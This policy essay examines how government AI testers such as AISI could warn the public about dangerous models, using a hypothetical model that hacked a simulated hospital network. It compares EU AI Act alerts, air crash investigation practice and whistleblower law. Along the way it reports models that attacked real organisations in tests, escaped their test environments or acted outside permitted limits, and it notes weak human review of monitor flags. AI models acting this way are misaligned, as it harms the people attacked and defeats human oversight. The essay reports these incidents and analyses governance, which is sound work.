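On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development. Stan (2026) explains in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they wanted the option to slow down later and weren't asking anyone to do so yet. Signing probably took little courage, since Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist had also signed and both companies endorsed the letter. The EPA staff who signed a letter against their own leaders in 2025 had a very different experience.

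On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced he was resigning from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and "gambling with our lives". His post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Forlini (2026). View counts don't measure how many people he persuaded, but British politicians reacted quickly. By the next day, a former minister, Darren Jones, had called for an international treaty, and Burnham was answering questions about AI in the House of Commons.

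Some of Coxon's colleagues supported him publicly while still employed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent. According to City AM, he wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He also thought current models posed little risk and that Anthropic was trying its best. An AISI researcher would probably have needed clearance to write anything similar.

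Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that others had given much the same warning before Coxon. His may have spread partly because he gave up shares in the company by leaving. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of them would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. Beall and colleagues cite earlier research that people place more trust in speakers who seem to act against their own interests.

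The public alarm of that autumn started outside government, though AISI had published relevant evidence first. In early July the institute warned that lower-budget tests can understate a model's hacking ability, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). In August it disclosed that models in one of its tests had attacked real people and organisations. But almost twelve weeks passed after Coxon's post before AISI's directors said publicly, on 30 November, that no known method could guarantee control of AI.

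The limits on AISI's staff may explain part of that gap. The directors may also have warned ministers earlier in private. Some of their evidence was new, including test results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November. It isn't known whether anyone at AISI wanted to speak in September and held back.

Evaluators could have made the September debate better informed. Jones noted that some people dismissed the warnings as "marketing hype" ahead of a public share sale, which Anthropic was preparing. AISI has no shares to sell and can compare models from several companies. It could have told the public which of Coxon's fears its tests supported and which were still forecasts. By November, its directors could publish a figure showing how few of the records flagged by Anthropic's automatic monitoring were ever read by a person. If AISI already had a similar figure in September, publishing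 it then would have given the public a fact to consider alongside Hubinger's 10 percent.

Evaluators couldn't have filled every gap. That same month, Representative Greg Casar complained that Anthropic had withheld logs of several security incidents and hadn't said how often models running inside the company had acted outside their permitted limits (Casar's office, 2026). Evaluators would know this only if the company told them. Forlini mainly criticized Coxon for not saying what people should do. Evaluators may have better answers to that than most people, but governments restrict recommendations more than any other kind of speech.

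When company employees raise a general worry about where AI is heading, a restrained government body can confirm the true parts later, and a delay of twelve weeks may be tolerable. The same delay is harder to accept in the hospital case, because only the company and AISI know about the attack and the model goes on sale in five weeks.

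## Rules that protect warnings

The hospital case becomes harder if the company and the minister both ask AISI to say nothing about the model that took over a simulated hospital network in seven of ten attempts. The company may fear for its launch, and the minister may be about to announce a data centre that the company will build. A good rule would still get a warning to hospitals, without revealing the method of attack or the company's design. The European Union has written rules of this kind for AI, and air crash investigators and official statisticians have worked under similar ones for decades.

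### The EU's exception for warnings

*Article 78* of the EU AI Act requires officials who enforce the Act to protect trade secrets, national security and their own investigations. But this duty does not affect the authorities' rights and obligations on "the dissemination of warnings". If the company's lawyers objected to a warning about the hospital model, the AI Office could cite that phrase. AISI and the US centre are not known to have a rule as explicit.

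The exception only preserves whatever power or duty to warn the authorities already have, and doesn't create one or set a deadline. It covers institutions, so an official who acted alone in warning hospitals couldn't rely on it. The article also tells authorities to request only strictly necessary data and to delete it once they no longer need it. That is fair to companies, but the evidence might be gone by the time of an inquiry into a missed warning.

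An analysis on a University of Oxford Faculty of Law blog (2025) argued that Article 78 appears balanced but creates a structural imbalance in practice. It proposed giving regulators access on confidential but enforceable terms. This would help the AI Office learn of a danger, though hospitals would still depend on the office to tell them.

### Alerts from independent experts

The European Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 outside experts on 1 June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Under the EU AI Act, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". A model that can attack hospitals would probably meet this test if its developer planned to sell it across Europe.

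The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. A majority of the panel's members, at least 31 of the 60, votes for the alert.
2. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to demand information, evaluate the model or ask the company to reduce the risk.
3. If it decides to do none of these, it closes the alert.

The two weeks start only when the alert is complete, and the AI Office can ask for more information first. The procedure doesn't require anyone to tell the public about the alert. The Commission must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, apart from confidential material, but the list of documents to publish doesn't mention alerts. A lawyer could argue that an alert counts as an opinion, but the AI Office could easily disagree.

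The panel may also struggle to see the evidence. A third of its members must support any request for company information needed for a task, and the AI Office can refuse it. If the office agrees, only the member leading the task and the contributors, of whom there are normally two, may read the material. So three experts could know about the hospital attack and have to persuade 28 colleagues who aren't allowed to see the file.

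The panel's members are better protected from dismissal than David Nutt was when he advised the British government on drugs. The Commission can dismiss them for a conflict of interest or for revealing confidential information, but disagreement with policy isn't a listed ground in the regulation. However, they serve renewable two-year terms, so an expert who wants another term might avoid annoying the Commission.

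No alert is publicly known to have reached the AI Office by early December 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes the panel's work up to 23 November without mentioning one. The panel had added questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped their test environments, and was still deciding what to work on first. Nobody has to publish an alert, so one could have been sent in secret. It is too early to say whether the alerts work.

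### The EU's powers over unreleased models

An alert is only as useful as the AI Office's powers to respond to it. The office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can request access, including to source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. The detailed rules for these evaluations took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

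So far the Commission seems to have mostly asked questions. Its first requests, in August, covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. Stanciuc (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations of both companies could open in December or January. The Commission said only that it was assessing their replies. It isn't known to have forced any company to hand over a model for testing.

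It is also unclear whether these powers apply to a model before release, because the AI Act exempts research. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this doubt about models that escape during testing. Stanciuc writes that Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. If the exemption does apply, the AI Office might have to wait until the hospital model is released to use its powers on it.

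### When silence counts as permission

Article 17a of the EU's Staff Regulations limits when an institution can stop its officials from publishing under their own names. An evaluator at the AI Office who wants to publish something about the Union's work must tell the institution in advance. The institution then has 30 working days to object in writing, and must show that the text could seriously harm the Union's legitimate interests. Missing the deadline counts as having no objection. American law gives FDA scientists similar protection.

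Two court cases from 2001, decided under an older version of the rule, show how far this protection goes. Michael Cwik, a Commission economist, asked to publish a lecture, and his managers refused because his views differed from the Commission's. The EU's highest court upheld a ruling against the refusal, so an official who asks permission can win if the employer's only objection is that it disagrees. Earlier that year the same court had upheld the dismissal of Bernard Connolly, another Commission economist, who published a book attacking European monetary union without asking permission.

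The rule would help a tester publish an article on why hospitals are vulnerable to AI, but it doesn't lift the separate duty to keep official information confidential, so the tester still couldn't disclose the score. Thirty working days is also too long, because that is six weeks and the hospital model goes on sale in five weeks.

Even so, AISI could copy the rule for papers that aren't urgent. A British manager can currently leave a draft unanswered for months. Under the European rule, a manager who wants to stop a paper has to give written reasons, which an inquiry could later read.

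### How air crash investigators handle companies

When the US National Transportation Safety Board investigates an air crash, it invites the aircraft makers, airlines and unions involved to lend their experts as "parties" to the investigation, because it has only about 400 staff. The parties help collect facts, but they don't write the Board's conclusions, and they can't release information about the investigation without the Board's approval. The Board publishes its findings along with a public file of interviews, test results and other evidence.

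This is roughly the reverse of AI testing in Britain and the United States, where the company can describe a government test in its system card while the testers need permission to speak.

The Board enforces the rule. In January 2024, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. A month later, the Board reported evidence that four bolts meant to hold the panel in place had been missing. That June, Boeing gave journalists unpublished details of the investigation. The Board cut off the company's access to the information investigators were producing and barred it from questioning witnesses at the public hearing.

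Congress also lets the Board publish relevant parts of cockpit voice transcripts, though not the recordings themselves. The Board may disclose trade secrets to protect public health and safety, after hearing the company's objections if there is time. A similar power could help the US centre. The Trade Secrets Act punishes only disclosures that no law authorises, so one sentence in a new statute could make it legal for the centre to issue a warning about the hospital model. That sentence wouldn't protect a tester who issued the warning on their own.

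By the Board's own count, governments and companies have adopted more than four-fifths of its recommendations. Flying has become much safer, though much of that is due to better engineering and stricter regulation. Companies also keep cooperating with the Board even though it regularly embarrasses them, which is more relevant evidence for AI. They have little choice, because the Board can subpoena evidence, and a company that refuses to help loses its chance to explain the facts.

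RAND's *Safety in the Skies* (1999) warned that parties facing lawsuits have a reason to steer an investigation. The Board's independence is also less secure than it once seemed. President Trump dismissed its vice-chair, Alvin Brown, in 2025, before his term ended.

*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a brief by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI about the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, suggests learning from incident reporting and independent scrutiny in aviation. One panel member warned, however, that such practices "may not be enough" for more capable AI. An investigation board would suit the Hugging Face case well, because something had already gone wrong. Nothing has happened yet in the hospital case, but aviation investigators also examine near misses, and a law could treat a sufficiently alarming test result as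 one.

### Whether integrity policies change behaviour

Scientific integrity policies protect findings made inside an agency. Canada published a model policy in 2018 for its departments to adapt. American agencies have written their own policies, which typically ban the suppression of findings and assign an official to handle complaints.

Surveys suggest that Canadian scientists became freer to speak to the media, but not because of the model policy. Among respondents to their union's surveys, the share who said they couldn't speak freely fell from 90 percent in 2013 to 53 percent in 2017. By then the government had changed and the union had negotiated a right to speak in its contract, but the model policy came a year later.

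The EPA's inspector general surveyed employees about the agency's scientific integrity policy in 2018, and fewer than a quarter replied. About nine in ten respondents had at least some familiarity with the policy. Of those who felt able to judge, 56 percent were satisfied with how the agency applied it, but 59 percent were dissatisfied with the agency's culture of scientific integrity.

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2019 that NIST, the US centre's parent agency, wasn't regularly checking whether its own policy worked. In 2022 the auditors found that none of the four health agencies they reviewed had procedures for reporting political interference. Some employees had seen what they thought was interference but didn't report it because they feared retaliation, didn't know how to report it or assumed that their leaders already knew.

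An agency's leaders can also rewrite the policy, as the Commerce Department did in August 2026 when it removed its ban on political interference. A statutory ban would be harder to remove. In the hospital case, an AISI policy against suppressing findings would give the testers something to cite, but they would be complaining to the organisation that had agreed to stay quiet.

### Publication dates set in advance

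Official statisticians make suppression easy to spot. British statistical bodies announce release dates at least four weeks ahead, and a chief statistician, not a minister, decides what is published and when. If the unemployment figures don't appear on the announced date, financial journalists will ask why. In 2017 the Office for National Statistics also stopped showing ministers its figures in advance, so they can't prepare a flattering account before the public sees them.

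A fixed publication date protects figures better than it protects the official responsible for them. On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published its monthly jobs report on schedule, although the report lowered earlier estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. President Trump dismissed the bureau's head, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. The public still got the figures, but the dismissal gave her successor a reason to worry about the next bad report.

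AI test results are harder to publish on a fixed schedule because testing starts when a company supplies a model. Announcing a date for the hospital report could reveal an unannounced product. AISI could instead publish all its recent results on four fixed days a year, with code names for unreleased models. Readers would notice if an issue was late or much shorter than usual. But if the next date fell two months after a model's launch, even an honest report would reach hospitals far too late.

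### Making AISI independent

The British government once planned to make AISI more independent of ministers. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said in November 2024 that legislation would turn it into an arm's-length body. Instead, the move to the Cabinet Office brought it closer to ministers.

Ministers can't edit the official economic forecasts published by Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility. But in September 2022 the chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced large tax cuts without asking the office for a forecast, and the lack of one added to the alarm in financial markets. Parliament responded in 2024 by letting the office assess major tax and spending plans without being asked.

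A similar law for AISI would need to let its director choose what to publish and when. In the hospital case, the director could then refuse the minister's request and warn hospitals within days. The government could still cut AISI's budget or appoint a more cautious director next time. The company could still refuse to share its next model, so AISI would also need a legal right of access.

Independence from ministers also doesn't guarantee independence from companies. In a September letter, a committee chair called it a "clear conflict of interest" that the chair of ARIA, a public research funder, planned to stay on while working as a lobbyist for Anthropic (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). A law on AISI should therefore restrict its leaders' outside jobs as well as ministers' powers.

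### A public log and a deadline

A log of tests would let outsiders see which results are missing. AISI could list each test when it starts, with a code name and a general subject such as hacking, and then publish a short summary by a fixed deadline. The summary would include the main result, how long the testers had and what kind of access they got, but not the method of attack.

After the Vioxx scandal, Congress required the sponsors of many clinical trials to register them publicly and post the results, usually within a year of completion. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre, 2020) examined 4,209 trials that were due to report. Sponsors had posted results for 64 percent of them, but only 41 percent had met the deadline. The government had not fined anyone for being late. The public register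 made it possible to count the missing results, but there was too little enforcement to get them all published.

The deadline also needs to be short. If AISI confirms the hospital result three weeks before launch, a 30-day limit would expire nine days after the model goes on sale. A seven-day limit for serious dangers would leave hospitals two weeks to prepare. The company might reasonably object that a week is too little to fix its model, but the summary could omit its name:

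> A model that may soon be on sale can take over a poorly defended hospital network without human help. Hospitals should install all security updates now.

This reveals very little about the company's design. Some readers might guess which company it was, especially if the log had only three or four entries a month.

### A right to dissent on the record

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets its staff file a "differing professional opinion" when they disagree with an official position on safety. The panel that reviews it includes someone the employee suggested. The employee can appeal the decision and ask the agency to publish the file.

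In 2013 Michael Peck, an inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used this procedure to argue that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that the plant could withstand nearby earthquakes. The procedure made senior staff answer his argument, but the agency rejected it. The public learned of the dispute only when the Associated Press reported it more than a year later, and the agency then released the file.

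Britain has a faster version for public spending. If a minister wants to spend money in a way that the department's top official considers improper or poor value, the official can ask for a written direction. If the minister gives one, the official must obey, but Parliament's auditors receive a copy and the government normally publishes it. In June 2015 a Cabinet Office official, Richard Heaton, asked for a direction before paying £3 million to Kids Company, a children's charity. Ministers told him to pay. The charity collapsed about six weeks later, and the public could see that ministers had made the decision.

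The same rule would work well for warnings. If the minister wanted to keep the hospital result quiet, AISI's director could demand a written order with reasons and an end date. A minister with a real security concern would have little trouble writing one, but a minister protecting a data centre announcement might decide that signing the order wasn't worth the risk.

Someone outside government would have to read orders that are too sensitive to publish. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee can handle secrets, but the prime minister has a say over when its reports appear. Its report on Russian interference was ready to publish in October 2019 but didn't come out until July 2020, after a general election. The law should therefore make a secret order lapse after a few weeks unless the committee agrees to extend it.

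### Protecting the person who tells

The last option is to make it safer for a tester to report a concern without going through anyone else. British whistleblowing law could name a body to receive reports about frontier AI and state that a tester's duty of confidence to a company doesn't count against them when they report to that body. The same protection should cover secondees and contractors, since they do the same tests. American law could protect a report about a dangerous private product without requiring the tester to prove official misconduct.

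The EU already has part of this. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool. But the tool mainly helps people who know that a company has broken the AI Act, and the company in the hospital case may not have broken any law.

Whistleblower protection also puts the burden on one frightened person. The other rules should make this rare.

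| Rule | What happens in the hospital case | How the company or minister could still defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| EU-style alert | Experts make an agency consider the danger, if they hear of it | The agency closes the alert |
| Independent AISI | The director can warn hospitals within days | The company withholds its next model, or ministers cut the budget |
| Public log with a seven-day deadline | Hospitals get a summary two weeks before launch | AISI labels the danger "not serious" |
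| Written order to stay silent | The minister must sign and give reasons | The minister signs, and the order stays secret for weeks |
| Wider whistleblowing law | A tester can safely tell a named body | The tester is too afraid, or the body does nothing |

The deadline and the written order would work best together. AISI would have to warn hospitals within a week unless a minister signed an order blocking the warning, so doing nothing would no longer keep the danger secret.

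### What lawmakers are considering

Members of Congress have proposed rules on access and whistleblowing but have paid less attention to what government evaluators may publish. Senator Charles Grassley, who chaired the Vioxx hearing, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors of AI companies who report dangers. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced that September, would require companies to submit advanced models to an Energy Department testing programme before releasing them.

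Neither bill is known to have passed, and both will lapse if they don't become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. The new Congress may therefore be more interested in regulation, though President Trump can still veto its bills.

In a September letter, ARI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, and 19 other organisations asked the Senate for binding safety standards and mandatory independent evaluations (ARI, 2026). They said evaluations should be "transparent" but didn't propose a deadline for publishing them. They mentioned whistleblower protection only among other measures that deserve attention.

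Britain has no bill that would make AISI independent or require it to publish. In October, *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described AISI as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew. In its letter, the House of Commons committee had asked Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, whether voluntary commitments were still enough or the government was considering new legal requirements. It wanted an answer by 18 September, but none appears to be public. Burnham's principles of 30 November include transparency and independent checks, but he proposed them for an international agreement. AISI could start a public log without such an agreement or a new law.
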